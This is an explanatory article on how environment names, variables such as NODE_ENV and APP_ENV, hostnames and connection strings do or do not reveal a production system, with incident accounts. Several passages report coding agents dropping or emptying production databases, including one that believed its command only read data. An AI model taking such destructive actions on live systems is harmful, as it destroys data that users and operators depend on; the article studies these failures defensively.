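# Names, hostnames, environment variables and tags as signs that a system is in production

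## What environments are, and what an agent can see of them

In software deployment, an environment is one running copy of a system together with the machines, data and settings it uses. Production, also called live, is the copy that real users and real data depend on. Most teams also keep other copies. Developers write and try out changes in a development environment, often on their own laptops. Teams check the changed code in a test environment, then do a last check before release in staging, a copy set up to resemble production. "Non-production" covers all three. Companies draw the boundaries differently, so what one calls test, another counts as part of development, and many use further names such as sandbox or demo.

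A person on the team usually knows which copy of a system is live because they set it up or a colleague told them. A coding agent, a language model that runs commands and edits files, mostly has to work this out from text. That text may include a machine's name (its hostname), a database address, a setting such as NODE_ENV=production, the name of a cloud project, or a tag, which is a key and value such as environment=production on a cloud resource. People chose these names for their own reasons, often long before any agent read them.

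### Why teams keep several copies

Testing can break a system, so it helps to have a second copy to test on. *OPS05-BP08 Use multiple environments*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists bad habits. In one, a team runs a load test on its production system and causes an outage. In another, a team loses data in production and tries to recreate the conditions there to find the cause, and has to take the application offline meanwhile to avoid losing more data. AWS advises giving developers sandboxes with few controls and tightening the controls as environments approach production.

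The copies usually differ in the data they hold and in who may change them. AWS's *Descriptions of example attributes* describes a typical arrangement in which sandboxes hold only public data, and development and test environments exclude sensitive production data. Changes to production go through automation, and people get write access only in emergencies. Data scientists are an exception, because they often need a development environment with sensitive production data. The arrangement is a reference model for customers to adapt, and the document gives no count of how many follow it.

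In practice, a development environment can have access to production. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers on one team whose development environments contained credentials that could reach production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of their agents ran DROP TABLE, the command that deletes a whole table, against production. The team lost nothing because both tables were temporary, and the developer had just made them and meant to rebuild them. But no control in the setup distinguished a temporary table from a critical one. Salomon, Shaked and Noga work for a security vendor and have not released the underlying records. Their account is evidence that such setups exist, but they make no claim about how common these setups are.

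### One code base, many copies

The copies of a system mostly run the same code, but their configuration connects one to the live database and another to a test database. The practice of keeping configuration outside the code owes much to The Twelve-Factor App, a set of rules for building web applications. The hosting company Heroku created the rules in 2011, according to *Twelve-Factor App Methodology is now Open Source* (Katz, 2024), and Adam Wiggins, a founder of Heroku, wrote them.

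The Twelve-Factor App's *I. Codebase* prescribes one code base per application and many "deploys", or running instances: typically a production site, one or more staging sites, and a local copy on every developer's machine. Its *III. Config* defines config as whatever is likely to vary between deploys, including database addresses, credentials for outside services, and values such as the site's public hostname. It requires all config to be stored in environment variables, which are named text values that a program inherits from the shell or service that starts it. A simple test of compliance is whether a team could publish its code at any moment without giving away a password.

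The Twelve-Factor App's *IV. Backing services* describes a database as an "attached resource" that the program finds through an address in its config. Changing the address lets the same code use a different database. In one example, the production database's hardware is failing, so the administrator starts a new server from a recent backup, detaches the old database and attaches the new one without changing the code. The restored server is then production, whatever name someone gave it when they created it.

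Some teams routinely swap servers' roles like this. In a blue–green deployment, one of two servers handles user traffic while the team installs and tests the next release on the other, and then the team switches the traffic over. The name "green" stays accurate throughout, but the server it refers to is production only part of the time.

Other advice in the method makes the copies harder to tell apart from the inside. The Twelve-Factor App's *X. Dev/prod parity* asks teams to keep development, staging and production as similar as possible, down to the type and version of the database, because small differences let code pass tests in staging and fail in production. An agent that inspects the software or the table definitions will therefore find little that distinguishes one copy from another. The Twelve-Factor App also rejects grouping settings under named environments, as the Ruby framework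 Rails does with development, test and production. It argues that such names multiply as a project grows, until one developer has his own "joes-staging", and recommends setting each variable independently. An application that follows this strictly has no variable naming its environment. Many teams add one anyway, and then nothing guarantees that the name and the database address agree.

### One short session

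Suppose someone asks an agent to clear last year's orders out of a shop's test database. In the setup that Anthropic's *Bash tool* describes for Claude models, the model replies with a command, and the developer's application runs it and sends the output back to the model as text.

The agent lists the files in the working directory and finds `src`, `package.json` and `.env`. It then reads `.env`, a plain text file from which many programs load their environment variables:

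```
NODE_ENV=development
CLOUD_PROJECT=shop-core
DATABASE_URL=postgres://app:PASSWORD@db-7.internal:5432/orders
```

The last value is a connection string, a line with everything a program needs to log in to a database. The agent copies it into a command that deletes all orders from before January, and the database returns `DELETE 48210`. Every copy of the database would return a reply in the same form.

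| Signal | Where the agent meets it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Hostname of the machine | Only in the output of a command such as `hostname`, which this agent did not run | The running process |
| `NODE_ENV=development` | `.env` | The running process |
| `db-7.internal` and `orders` | `.env`, and again in the delete command | The target |
| `shop-core` | `.env` | The container, if the database is in that project |
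| Tag on the database | Nowhere in this session; the agent would have to query the cloud provider | The target |

The process is the running program, here the shop application or the agent's own shell. The target is whatever the command changes. The container is the cloud project or account in which the provider groups the target with other resources, permissions and billing. (This is unrelated to the software term "container", which means a packaged program.) In this session the only word about an environment is "development", and it describes the process. The deletion happened at `db-7`, and the agent had read only a number about that target. The settings file would look the same if a developer had pasted the live database's address into it to chase a bug.

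A variable can mislead even as a description of a process, because an agent's commands may not run in the process the variable came from. Anthropic's bash tool keeps one shell alive, so a variable set in one command is still there for the next. But its coding agent, Claude Code, runs each command in a separate process, and Anthropic warns that variables do not persist between commands. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code settings file can also replace a value inherited from the developer's shell. In OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, an example setting for its coding agent, Codex, includes only two variables, PATH and HOME. An agent with that setting would find no NODE_ENV in its shell, even if the application runs with one.

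A command's target can depend on an earlier event that does not appear in the command. The agent in *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) had broad access in development and narrow access in production. It reached the company's clusters, groups of machines managed together, through kubectl, a tool whose environment context had to be switched by hand. The same command acts on whichever cluster the last switch selected.

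In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave four small open-weight models, of 8 to 12 billion parameters, routine jobs in a synthetic shop with production and staging data. They used Valkey, a data store that identifies its databases by number, and put production in database 0, where every connection starts, and staging in database 1. They gave the models a note describing this layout. In 23 of 432 trials, a model trying to clean up staging emptied production instead, because it sent the command that empties the current database without first switching to database 1. Kaya and colleagues attribute these errors to their own layout, which is fair because the same command would have been correct with the numbers reversed.

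### Two errors and what they cost

An agent that judges whether a system is in production can mistake a production system for a non-production one (missed production) or a non-production system for a production one (a false alarm).

When an agent fails to recognize a production system, the harm depends mostly on what somebody can undo afterwards. Kaya and colleagues begin with three incidents from 2025 and 2026 in which agents deleted production databases, and each time the data was recovered from a layer the agent could not reach. They also ran scripted mistakes, with no model involved, against four database engines. On PostgreSQL, 17 of 21 mistakes permanently destroyed protected records when there was no backup, and none did with the minimum backup that the vendor documents. That backup was made just after the data was loaded, and no real orders arrived between the backup and the mistake,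 so recovery was easier than it would be after most accidents.

Permissions give limited protection against running a command in the wrong environment. A cleanup meant for staging but directed at production got past every permission setting and command filter that Kaya and colleagues tried, because the statement was ordinary apart from its target and the agent was allowed to run it.

A false alarm interrupts work because the agent stops and waits for someone to confirm that the scratch database is a scratch database. One interruption is trivial, but frequent ones wear out the people who answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. It also describes a coding study in which 1,053 paid testers were shown a clearly dangerous command in one prompt partway through. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, with the rate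 falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. None of these figures measures the rate of false alarms about production, since the prompts covered commands of every kind. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic reviewer to replace the prompts. The decline over a session still matters here because it suggests how false alarms could lead to the more serious error, a destructive action in production. The developers whom Salomon and colleagues describe had turned approvals off because routine confirmations interrupted their work, and their agents then dropped tables in production with no independent check.

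Destroying a system can do serious harm even when an agent has correctly identified it as non-production. AWS notes that a long outage of a development environment can have a significant impact on a business, and that losing a test environment severely impairs the business's ability to check important changes. On the ten-point scale that Anthropic used to grade harm in real sessions, deleting rows from a production database is a 7 and overwriting a local scratch file is a 0. Deleting a shared development database that ten people need the next morning would fall somewhere in between.

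### How much a name is worth: an invented example

How much a name should change the estimated probability that a system is in production depends on how many production and non-production systems have such a name. For example, a hypothetical company might have 100 databases, 20 of them in production.

| Name of the database | Production | Non-production | Total | Chance of production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
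| Contains "prod" | 13 | 3 | 16 | 13 ÷ 16 = 81% |
| Unmarked | 6 | 18 | 24 | 6 ÷ 24 = 25% |
| Non-production name ("test", "dev", "staging") | 1 | 59 | 60 | 1 ÷ 60 = 1.7% |
| All | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% |

Before anyone looks at its name, a randomly chosen database has a 20% chance of being production. Once the name is known, only one row of the table applies, and the chance is the number of production databases in that row divided by the row's total. "Prod" in the name raises the chance to 81%, and a non-production name lowers it to 1.7%. A missing label changes it only slightly, to 25%, because production and non-production databases go unmarked at similar rates here (6 of 20 and 18 of 80). An agent that sees "prod" in a name needs the 81% figure, which is easy to confuse with the share of production databases that have "prod" in their names (13 of 20, or 65%).

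Going by names alone, an agent would mistake three non-production databases for production and one production database for non-production among the 76 marked databases. The percentages would not carry over to another company, even one with the same naming habits. If only 5 in 100 databases were production, the chance that a database named "prod" is production would fall to about 48%, and the chance for one with a non-production name would fall to about 0.4%.

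A 1.7% chance of hitting production on each deletion adds up over many deletions. Over 1,000 independent deletions, each of a database drawn at random from those with non-production names, about 17 (1,000 × 1/60) would be expected to hit production. The chance of at least one hit passes one half at the 42nd deletion. Real deletions are not independent, because an agent that works for one team meets the same few databases repeatedly. Across many teams the average would still be about 17 per 1,000, but all the hits would come from teams that use a mislabelled database.

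## NODE_ENV and other environment variables that name the environment

In the invented session, `NODE_ENV=development` described the shop application, not the database that the agent deleted from. `NODE_ENV` is easy to misread this way because its name and usual values seem to identify which copy of a system is running. Software mostly uses it to choose between speed and ease of debugging, and many teams have good reason to set it to "production" on a server that no customer has ever used.

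### Where NODE_ENV came from and what it changes

Node.js runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, mostly on servers. The convention of setting NODE_ENV began in libraries written for it. Express, a framework for building web servers on Node.js, popularized the variable, according to DZone's *What You Should Know About NODE_ENV*. Express once had its own variable, EXPRESS_ENV. An old Express change log shows that its developers removed support for that name, by then "long deprecated", in the release after version 1.0.7, which dates from February 2011.

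Copes explains in *Servers and environment* that Node.js itself does nothing with NODE_ENV, which has no value until a developer or hosting platform sets one. Libraries read the variable and change their behavior accordingly.

Setting NODE_ENV to "production" makes Express cache compiled page templates and generated CSS files and send shorter error messages, according to Express' *Production best practices*. *Production best practices* adds that tests indicate a threefold gain in performance, but it does not describe the tests. Version 3 of Express also indented its JSON replies by two spaces in development and not at all in production. A long error message or indented JSON can therefore suggest which mode a server runs in, but not whose data it holds.

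The variable also affects which packages the package manager npm installs. A JavaScript project lists the packages it needs to run separately from those that only its developers need, such as test tools. With NODE_ENV=production, npm skips the developers' packages, as the developer Gleb Bahmutov describes. An agent that finds the test tools missing may be looking at a live server, or at any other machine where somebody installed the packages with this setting.

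### Two jobs for one variable

In Rails, the variable RAILS_ENV does a similar job to NODE_ENV. In *Config*, schneems (2017), a Ruby engineer at Heroku, argues that RAILS_ENV controls both behavior and credentials, which ought to be separate. Behavior covers whether the application caches pages, which libraries it loads, and which actions are acceptable, such as wiping the database between test runs. By credentials, he means every setting that decides which database, email provider or payment service the application uses.

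A staging server needs to behave like production but use different credentials. If RAILS_ENV selects both the behavior and the credentials, setting it to "production" may connect the staging server to live services. Setting it to "staging" can make the server behave differently from production, and a team that copies the production settings file to prevent this may also copy the live credentials.

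The maintainers of Node.js object to NODE_ENV for much the same reason. Testing becomes unreliable when code checks the value and behaves differently for "development" and "production", so they call setting it to anything except "production" an antipattern (a common practice that causes trouble). Reviewers also have to guess what such a check is for. In *Don't be fooled by NODE_ENV*, Connolly flags every check for "production" and asks whether the developer meant the live environment or the optimized JavaScript build.

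In *NODE_ENV Considered Harmful*, Colin Ihrig objects to code that runs slowly unless someone configures it to run fast, though he finds it helpful to have a variable that records how a project is running. He has come across several Express projects in production without NODE_ENV=production, and at least one had run that way for years. Ihrig worries about the lost performance, but an agent that checked NODE_ENV on one of those servers would also have found it unset or set to the wrong value, even though the system had real users.

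### Why "production" may appear on every copy

Ihrig advises Node.js users to set NODE_ENV=production everywhere and never think about it again. The Node.js maintainers also say to always run with that value. The advice is sensible for performance and testing, but a team that follows it can't use the variable to tell its live system from the others.

Hosting companies and frameworks apply the same advice without the team having to decide. Heroku made NODE_ENV=production the default for Node.js applications on 24 July 2015 (*Node.js applications now default to NODE_ENV=production*, 2015). Heroku's *deploying to a custom rails environment* recommends RAILS_ENV=production for all Rails applications, including staging apps and review apps (temporary copies for looking at a proposed change). Next.js, a framework for building websites, sets NODE_ENV itself, and its `next build` command uses "production"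 even on a developer's laptop.

Heroku warns against setting RAILS_ENV=staging because Rails code often contains checks such as `Rails.env.production?`, which developers expect to return true on any Heroku server. With RAILS_ENV=staging, the check returns false, both in the team's own code and in every library that uses it. A misspelled environment name in a check produces no error, because Rails does not test whether that environment exists. When schneems started answering support tickets for Ruby applications at Heroku, he found that RAILS_ENV=staging caused most of the "impossible" behavior. He wrote an article about it and made Heroku show a warning during deployment.

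How strongly the word "production" indicates a live system therefore depends on the company's policy. Suppose a company runs 100 copies of its applications, with 20 live, 30 on staging and preview servers, and 50 on laptops.

| How the company sets NODE_ENV | Copies with "production" | Live copies among them | Chance of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different value for each environment | 20 | 20 | 100% |
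| "production" on all servers, "development" on laptops | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| "production" everywhere | 100 | 20 | 20% |

If every copy sets NODE_ENV to "production", the chance that a given copy is live is 20%, the same as an agent would have estimated without reading the variable. If laptops use "development" instead, the variable usefully separates laptops from servers, but most copies marked "production" are still not live.

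Omissions like those Ihrig saw also make a missing variable weaker evidence that a system is not in production. Suppose a company sets the variable to "production" on its servers but forgets two live ones, and leaves it unset for the 50 copies on laptops. An agent that finds no value could be on any of those 52 copies, so the chance that it is in production is 3.8%. That chance is low for reading a file but high for deleting a database that has no backup.

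### One value per environment

Some teams instead give each environment its own value. In June 2013, the software company 37signals ran its product Basecamp in six Rails environments, according to Signal v. Noise's *beyond the default rails environments*. The company had added beta, staging and rollout to the standard development, test and production. Each added environment had its own settings file based on the production one.

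The names were distinct, but only one of the three added environments was separate from customers and their data:

- Beta servers ran unfinished features against the production database, so that employees could use the features in their daily work.
- Staging ran on a backup of the production database, and the company tested changes to the database's structure there.
- Rollout received 10% of all Basecamp accounts when a feature was about to launch.

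An agent that treated any value other than "production" as safe would have been wrong about beta, where a delete command would have reached live records, and about rollout, which served paying customers. The company's developers had to avoid the same rule in code, and the article warns against scattering `Rails.env.production?` checks through an application with this many environments.

Bahmutov began with a simpler version of the practice, setting NODE_ENV to "development", "staging" or "production", and gives two reasons to avoid it for staging. The first is that npm installs development dependencies along with the rest when NODE_ENV=staging. If someone has wrongly listed a package the application needs as a development dependency, the application works on staging but crashes in production, where the package is missing.

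Bahmutov's other objection came from the fix he tried. A separate npm setting, NPM_CONFIG_PRODUCTION=true, makes npm leave out the developers' packages on staging as well, but it also changes NODE_ENV to "production" for every script that npm starts. On his staging server, `node ./start.js` ran with "staging", while `npm start` ran the same file with "production" and loaded the production settings. His team noticed when error reports from staging appeared on the production dashboard, and they found the cause before the server had corrupted any data. An agent that checked with `echo $NODE_ENV` first would have read "staging" and then worked on production by running a script through npm.

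Bahmutov considers forcing NODE_ENV to the right value when a program starts, but a team would have to do that in every program, including the scripts that change the database. He prefers to leave NODE_ENV alone and choose the settings with another variable, SETTINGS.

### A separate variable for the deployment

Many JavaScript teams name the environment in a separate variable, APP_ENV. Next.js permits only "production", "development" and "test" in NODE_ENV, so its *Non-Standard `NODE_ENV`* page suggests APP_ENV to anyone who needs a staging environment. Other values in NODE_ENV may make packages behave unexpectedly or stop the build from removing code that can never run.

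The Villa Life's *ADR-0055* (2025) shows one project adopting this arrangement. On 28 October 2025, the team accepted this decision record, a short document that explains a technical choice and lists the rejected alternatives. NODE_ENV now records how the framework builds and runs the code, and APP_ENV records where the team has deployed it. The project's settings also include DATABASE_ENVIRONMENT, which names the database.

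| Copy of the system | NODE_ENV | APP_ENV | DATABASE_ENVIRONMENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's machine | development | development | local |
| Automated tests | test | development | not given |
| Preview of a proposed change | production | preview | not given |
| Staging | production | staging | supabase-staging |
| Live system | production | production | supabase-production |

Three of the five copies have NODE_ENV=production, and APP_ENV distinguishes them. The team rejected using NODE_ENV alone because setting it to "staging" would switch off Next.js' optimizations and conflict with what most libraries expect. It also rejected separate settings files, which would have left the meaning of NODE_ENV unclear, and the name DEPLOYMENT_ENV, which is more explicit but longer. The record describes APP_ENV as the industry standard but gives no evidence.

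The three variables can mislead an agent about which database a command will reach. DATABASE_ENVIRONMENT comes closest to describing the target, but the record's code does not use it to choose a database. The code checks whether NODE_ENV is "test" and uses one of two database addresses depending on the result. If someone put the live address into the staging settings, the application would connect to the live database while all three variables kept their staging values.

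The project also passes the deployment's name to the code that runs in users' browsers. The default is "development", so a live deployment with the variable missing would be labelled "development" there. Next.js fixes such browser values when it builds the application. If a team builds once for staging and then moves the same build to production, the browser code keeps the staging value.

APP_ENV works differently in different frameworks. In the Villa Life project, it is mainly a label that code can check. In Blitz.js, a framework built on Next.js, APP_ENV=staging makes the program load an additional settings file, `.env.staging`, according to Blitz.js' *Custom Environment Variables*. Changing the variable in Blitz.js can therefore change which database the program uses.

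### Defaults that point in opposite directions

A missing variable needs as much care as a present one, because frameworks differ in what they assume when it is unset. Express defaults to "development" according to *Application Object*, a reference for version 3, and Copes reports the same default for Express today. The ASP.NET Core web framework instead assumes Production, according to Microsoft's *ASP.NET Core runtime environments*. Rails checks a more general variable, RACK_ENV, and assumes development if that is also unset, according to Write Software Well's *Rails Environments*. In Next.js, the default depends on the command being run. Laravel, a PHP framework, reads settings through a function that lets each application supply its own default, as the Laravel documentation shows.

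| Variable and framework | Usual values | Meaning when unset | Who usually sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NODE_ENV in Express | development, production | development | The developer's shell, the server's startup service, or a host such as Heroku |
| NODE_ENV in Next.js | development, test, production; no others allowed | development for `next dev`, production for all other commands | Next.js, or the testing tool |
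| RAILS_ENV in Rails | development, test, production, and any the team adds | The value of RACK_ENV, otherwise development | The team or its host; Rails sets "test" when it runs tests |
| APP_ENV in Laravel | local, staging, production | The default in the application's configuration file | The team, in `.env` |
| ASPNETCORE_ENVIRONMENT in ASP.NET Core | Development, Staging, Production; any text works | Production | `launchSettings.json` on a developer's machine; server, container or Azure settings elsewhere |

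Three other common systems fit this pattern only loosely. The Java framework Spring uses profiles, which each team names itself, and falls back on one called "default". Django, a Python framework, has no standard variable for the environment's name. Its DJANGO_SETTINGS_MODULE selects a settings file, which may or may not have "production" in its name. The hosting company Vercel sets VERCEL_ENV to "production", "preview" or "development", and a preview deployment there can have NODE_ENV=production and VERCEL_ENV=preview.

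The defaults affect which machines lack the variable. A developer who uses Express can leave NODE_ENV unset on a laptop, and the person who sets up the live server is supposed to add it, so a missing NODE_ENV beside an Express application is weak evidence of a laptop. With ASP.NET Core, a missing variable suggests a live server instead, because a new project's launch file normally sets the variable to Development on the laptop, and Microsoft says that file is not included when the team publishes the application. The live server can run without the variable. On Microsoft's Azure App Service, applications run as Production unless somebody changes the setting.

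When a developer starts the application with the launch file, the file's values override the system's, so an agent that reads ASPNETCORE_ENVIRONMENT in a shell may see a different value from the one the application uses. ASP.NET Core also reads DOTNET_ENVIRONMENT, and which of the two variables takes precedence depends on how the application starts. The startup log is a better guide to the process's environment because it includes a line such as `Hosting environment: Staging`, but it does not identify the database.

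### How uniformly teams use these variables

Even tools that read the same variable disagree about its values. Ihrig has seen both "dev" and "development", and both "prod" and "production". Vike, another tool for building websites, treats "development", "dev", an empty value and a missing one as development. It treats every other value, including "prod" and "staging", as production, according to Vike's *process.env.NODE_ENV*. Express turns on its production caching only for the full word "production", so a server with NODE_ENV=prod can be in production mode for Vike but not for Express.

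Rails teams also vary in how they name environments. In an example by xiaoronglv, a growing team has environments named demo, staging, and staging-1 to staging-4. Teotti reports often seeing develop, staging and pre_production, usually with settings copied from production. *Chapter 12. Production Concerns*, from an O'Reilly book on Node.js and Express, advises developers to use only development, test and production, because Express and other packages may behave differently depending on those names and a "staging" environment cannot automatically inherit production behavior.

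These accounts show that several conventions are in use, but none includes a count of the teams that follow each. Counting values in public code would help only partly. Settings files often contain passwords, so Next.js' standard project template keeps every `.env` file out of the shared code. The files that teams publish are likely to be examples with development values, which would reveal little about what runs on live servers.

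### Reading a staging server marked production

Suppose an agent has to clear old test orders from a staging system. It logs in to the server and checks two variables:

```
$ echo $NODE_ENV
production
$ echo $APP_ENV
staging
```

An agent that checked only NODE_ENV might report that it had reached the live system and ask for confirmation. That would be a false alarm, because the Villa Life record prescribes exactly this pair of values for staging. If APP_ENV were missing, the agent would be left with something like the 40% in the invented company, and asking would be reasonable.

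APP_ENV=staging shows what the server is for, but not which database the application uses. At 37signals, an application on a server correctly marked "beta" would have used the production database.

Changing the variable to make the work safer is a mistake, and the effect of the change depends on the application. If the database address comes from a single DATABASE_URL, setting NODE_ENV=development changes caching and error messages, but deletions still go to the same database. In a Rails application that lists its databases by environment, changing RAILS_ENV changes the database itself. In an example from schneems, a developer on a staging console can't reproduce a bug, wonders whether production behaves differently, and tries RAILS_ENV=production. The staging server happens to hold credentials for all environments, so the developer is now experimenting on the live system and brings it down.

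schneems tells this story in reply to a developer who wanted to keep RAILS_ENV=staging as a safety net. He calls that an illusion of safety and would rather the staging server had no production credentials. He also added a check to Rails against accidentally dropping production databases, but points out that a framework cannot detect every dangerous action. The code for sending an email or charging a card looks the same in both environments, but running it is normal in production and wrong in staging.

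### Reading a laptop with a live database address

The opposite case is a laptop where NODE_ENV=development is correct and the database is live. Suppose a developer builds the shop with Next.js and asks an agent to test a new delete function. The project has two settings files:

```
# .env.development
DATABASE_URL=postgres://app:PASSWORD@localhost:5432/orders

# .env.local
DATABASE_URL=postgres://app:PASSWORD@db-7.internal:5432/orders
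```

The agent opens `.env.development`, whose name matches the value of NODE_ENV, and finds `localhost`, the laptop itself. But the developer pasted the live address into `.env.local` last month to chase a bug and forgot to remove it. Next.js looks for each variable in a fixed order and stops at the first value it finds:

1. the environment that the program inherited when it started
2. `.env.development.local`
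3. `.env.local`
4. `.env.development`
5. `.env`

The application therefore connects to `db-7.internal`, and the agent's test deletes real orders. Every label the agent read was accurate, including the address in `.env.development`, which the application never used. If the developer had exported an address in the shell before starting Next.js, it would have overridden all four files.

The agent could have avoided this by checking which value the application would use. Next.js provides its settings loader as a separate package, `@next/env`, and a short script can call it and print the database's host without the password. Here the script would print `db-7.internal`. The agent could not tell from that name that the database was live, but the name differs from the `localhost` it expected, which is reason enough to stop and ask.

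Development mode can also increase the damage. Sails, another Node.js framework, can automatically change a database's tables to match the application's code. According to DZone, it forces a safe setting for such changes only when NODE_ENV is "production". A laptop in development mode lacks that protection even when it is connected to the live database.

Developers sometimes deliberately run an application in development mode with the production variables loaded, and the Blitz.js documentation includes a command for doing so. schneems describes the reverse happening by accident, when a developer sets RAILS_ENV=production on a laptop to measure a slow page and the page sends email to everyone in the database. His remedy, as with the staging server, is to give the laptop only development credentials for the email and payment services. The developer can then set RAILS_ENV to anything without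 emailing a customer or charging a card.

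## Test commands that reached live databases, and the check Rails added

The agent's test on the laptop deleted some live orders. A full test suite could have emptied every table, because many suites begin by erasing whatever database they connect to. In the accidents below, people ran ordinary test and setup commands on the wrong target, so the main thing they could have checked was the target's address.

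### The fields of a connection string

The invented shop's address is `postgres://app:PASSWORD@db-7.internal:5432/orders`.

| Field | In the example | Could it name the environment? | What it usually contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `postgres` | No | The type of database |
| User | `app` | Yes | The application's name, or a role such as "admin" |
| Password | `PASSWORD` | Yes, but nobody should rely on it | A random string |
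| Host | `db-7.internal` | Yes | A machine's name, a provider's address or `localhost` |
| Port | `5432` | Only if the team has agreed on a number | The standard number for that type of database |
| Database name | `orders` | Yes | The application's name, sometimes with an ending such as `_test` |

Test databases tend to have the clearest names. The test script of AppEnlight, an application for monitoring other software, creates a database called `appenlight_test` and a user called `test`. A new Rails project also gets database names that end in the environment's name. These names are practical because a laptop usually runs a single database server, and the development and test databases on it need different names. A live database often has a server to itself, so its creator can call it `orders`. An agent therefore learns something from finding `_test` in the address but very little from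 finding `orders`.

Tests can use remote databases, so a remote host doesn't prove that a database is in production. Peterson, who worked at Heroku, needed a newer version of PostgreSQL than his testing service offered. He used a service called postgression, which returned the address of a new remote database on Heroku's database service. He wanted a new one for every test run. An agent that took every remote host for production would have raised a false alarm on each run.

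### GitHub and Travis CI: tests that erase first

In November 2010, an engineer at the code-hosting company GitHub was upgrading its continuous integration system, which runs tests automatically when somebody changes the code. According to GitHub's *Today's Outage*, a configuration error made the system run against the production environment instead of the test environment.

GitHub's test suite once destroyed the production database. The suite destroyed and re-created its database before every run, which gave each run a known starting point and let developers test versions of the code that needed different tables.

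The engineers began restoring the latest backup but left out the table of site events, which was so large that restoring it would have kept the site down longer. Without it, users' dashboards and profiles could be blank, and GitHub expected to need several days to restore the events. GitHub was also restoring users and repositories created since the backup, but warned that changes to pull requests might be lost.

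GitHub does not explain which setting was wrong, or whether the live database had "production" in its name. A clear name might not have helped, because the suite runs automatically and nobody reads the address. GitHub's main remedy was to make production machines unreachable from the test machine, so a suite with the wrong address fails to connect, whatever the name. This works well for a machine that only runs tests, but it's harder to do on a developer's laptop, because developers sometimes need to look at live data.

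Travis CI, a company that runs tests for other developers, had a similar accident on 13 March 2018. Konstantin Haase wrote in the company's report, quoted in the newsletter SRE Weekly, that at 12:04 UTC somebody there accidentally ran a query that truncated (emptied) every table in the production database. The evidence for the cause is second-hand. According to a one-line summary in danluu's *A List of Post-mortems!*, an accidental environment variable made tests truncate the production database.

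A live address left in DATABASE_URL would fit that summary, but the list does not name the variable. RAILS_ENV=production could have had the same effect in an application that lists its databases by environment. Preventing a repeat would require knowing which variable caused the problem, since a check on RAILS_ENV can't catch a wrong DATABASE_URL.

The mistake with DATABASE_URL is easy to make. Suppose a developer at the invented shop looks up one live order in the morning and runs the tests in the same terminal after lunch:

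```
$ export DATABASE_URL=postgres://app:PASSWORD@db-7.internal:5432/orders
$ psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c "SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = 9120"
$ RAILS_ENV=test bundle exec rspec
```

The exported address stays set until the developer changes it or closes the terminal. Rails gives DATABASE_URL priority over the address in its settings file, so the tests run on the live database even though RAILS_ENV is "test". Heroku used to overwrite the settings file on its servers, but since Rails 4.1 it has relied on this Rails feature, which also works on a laptop. An agent whose shell keeps its variables between commands could make the same mistake, and the harmless lookup in the second line would give no warning.

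A changed default can redirect a command even when nobody has set a variable. The University of Cambridge's *GitLab Data Loss Incident Report* describes a recovery test that overwrote the university's live GitLab code-hosting site because the default target had changed from the test site to production. Staff were dealing with a spike in load at the time and only afterwards recognized the signs of a restore to the wrong site. Unsure which backup was which, they decided to keep the site as it was, and users had to recover lost work by hand from a parallel copy.

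### Keepthescore: a function written for localhost

On the evening of 17 October 2020, the sole developer of Keepthescore, an online scoreboard, ran a function that was supposed to reset the database on his own computer. It emptied the live one. KeepTheScore (2020) includes the code, with a comment at the top that it works only on localhost "to prevent catastrophe". These two lines, shortened here, did the damage:

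```
local_db = PostgresqlDatabase(..., host='localhost', ...)
local_db.drop_tables([Game, Player, Round, Score, Order])
```

The developer had also given the development database a different user and password. He restored a daily backup within half an hour but lost about seven hours of scores. He could not work out how the function had reached production.

He explained the cause in an update in May 2022. The function did open a connection to the local database. But Game, Player and the other items in the list are classes. Each class represents one table and had its own database connection. Those connections went to the live database because he had not set FLASK_ENV=development (Flask is the Python framework he used). His code editor normally set the variable, but that evening he had run the script from the command line. A coding agent also works from the command line, so it would need the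 variable set in its own shell.

Reading the function carefully would not have shown which database it was going to change, because it contains the right address and a separate set of credentials, and its last line prints "Initialized the local database." regardless of which database's tables it dropped. The developer needed to print the host from the connection that the table classes used.

The missing variable did this much harm only because the laptop had live credentials. Without them, the script could not have logged in to the live database. In a discussion on the site Indie Hackers, *I deleted the production database by accident* (2020), a commenter advised keeping production variables only on the production server. The founder replied that his development machine had access to them and that he needed to change his policy.

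He concluded that a function that deletes a database is too dangerous to keep, partly because testing its safety mechanism would mean running the function against production. But he could have tested it with a spare database by putting the spare's address in the production settings, running the function without FLASK_ENV, and checking whether the spare was deleted.

Agents have inherited live credentials in the same way. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* traces a loss to a coding agent that picked up production credentials from a stray `.env` file on a developer's machine. The session record contained the command and the agent's notes, which show that the agent believed the command would only read data. A rule to check the environment before every deletion might not have helped, because the agent did not think it was deleting anything.

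### How localhost can lead to another machine

The Keepthescore function failed because it did not stay on localhost, but a command that does connect to localhost can still change a database on another machine through port forwarding. A port is a number that directs a connection to one program on a machine, and the databases MySQL and MariaDB normally use 3306. SSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, can listen on a port of the developer's laptop and pass everything it receives to a port on another machine. Developers use this to reach databases that accept connections only from inside a company's network.

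The developer whage describes an accident of this kind from 2023 in *Accidentally deleting a prod DB*. While setting up an old medical application on a laptop, whage wanted to look at the structure of the live database and ran:

```
ssh <destination-host> -L 0.0.0.0:3306:172.18.0.2:3306
```

From then on, anything sent to port 3306 on the laptop went to the live database. Three more steps led to the loss:

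1. whage set up the local database with an unaltered copy of the production configuration, so the live user name and password were the same as the local ones.
2. whage exported the structure of the live tables to a file, without the data. The export program, mysqldump, by default writes a DROP TABLE command before each command that creates a table.
3. whage loaded the file into what was supposed to be the local database, at port 3306 of 127.0.0.1, the numeric address of localhost. The forwarding was still on, so the file deleted and re-created the live tables.

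The database had held years of medical data on thousands of patients. The client's IT staff had nightly snapshots of the whole server, and whage expected to lose little data because the accident happened on a Saturday afternoon.

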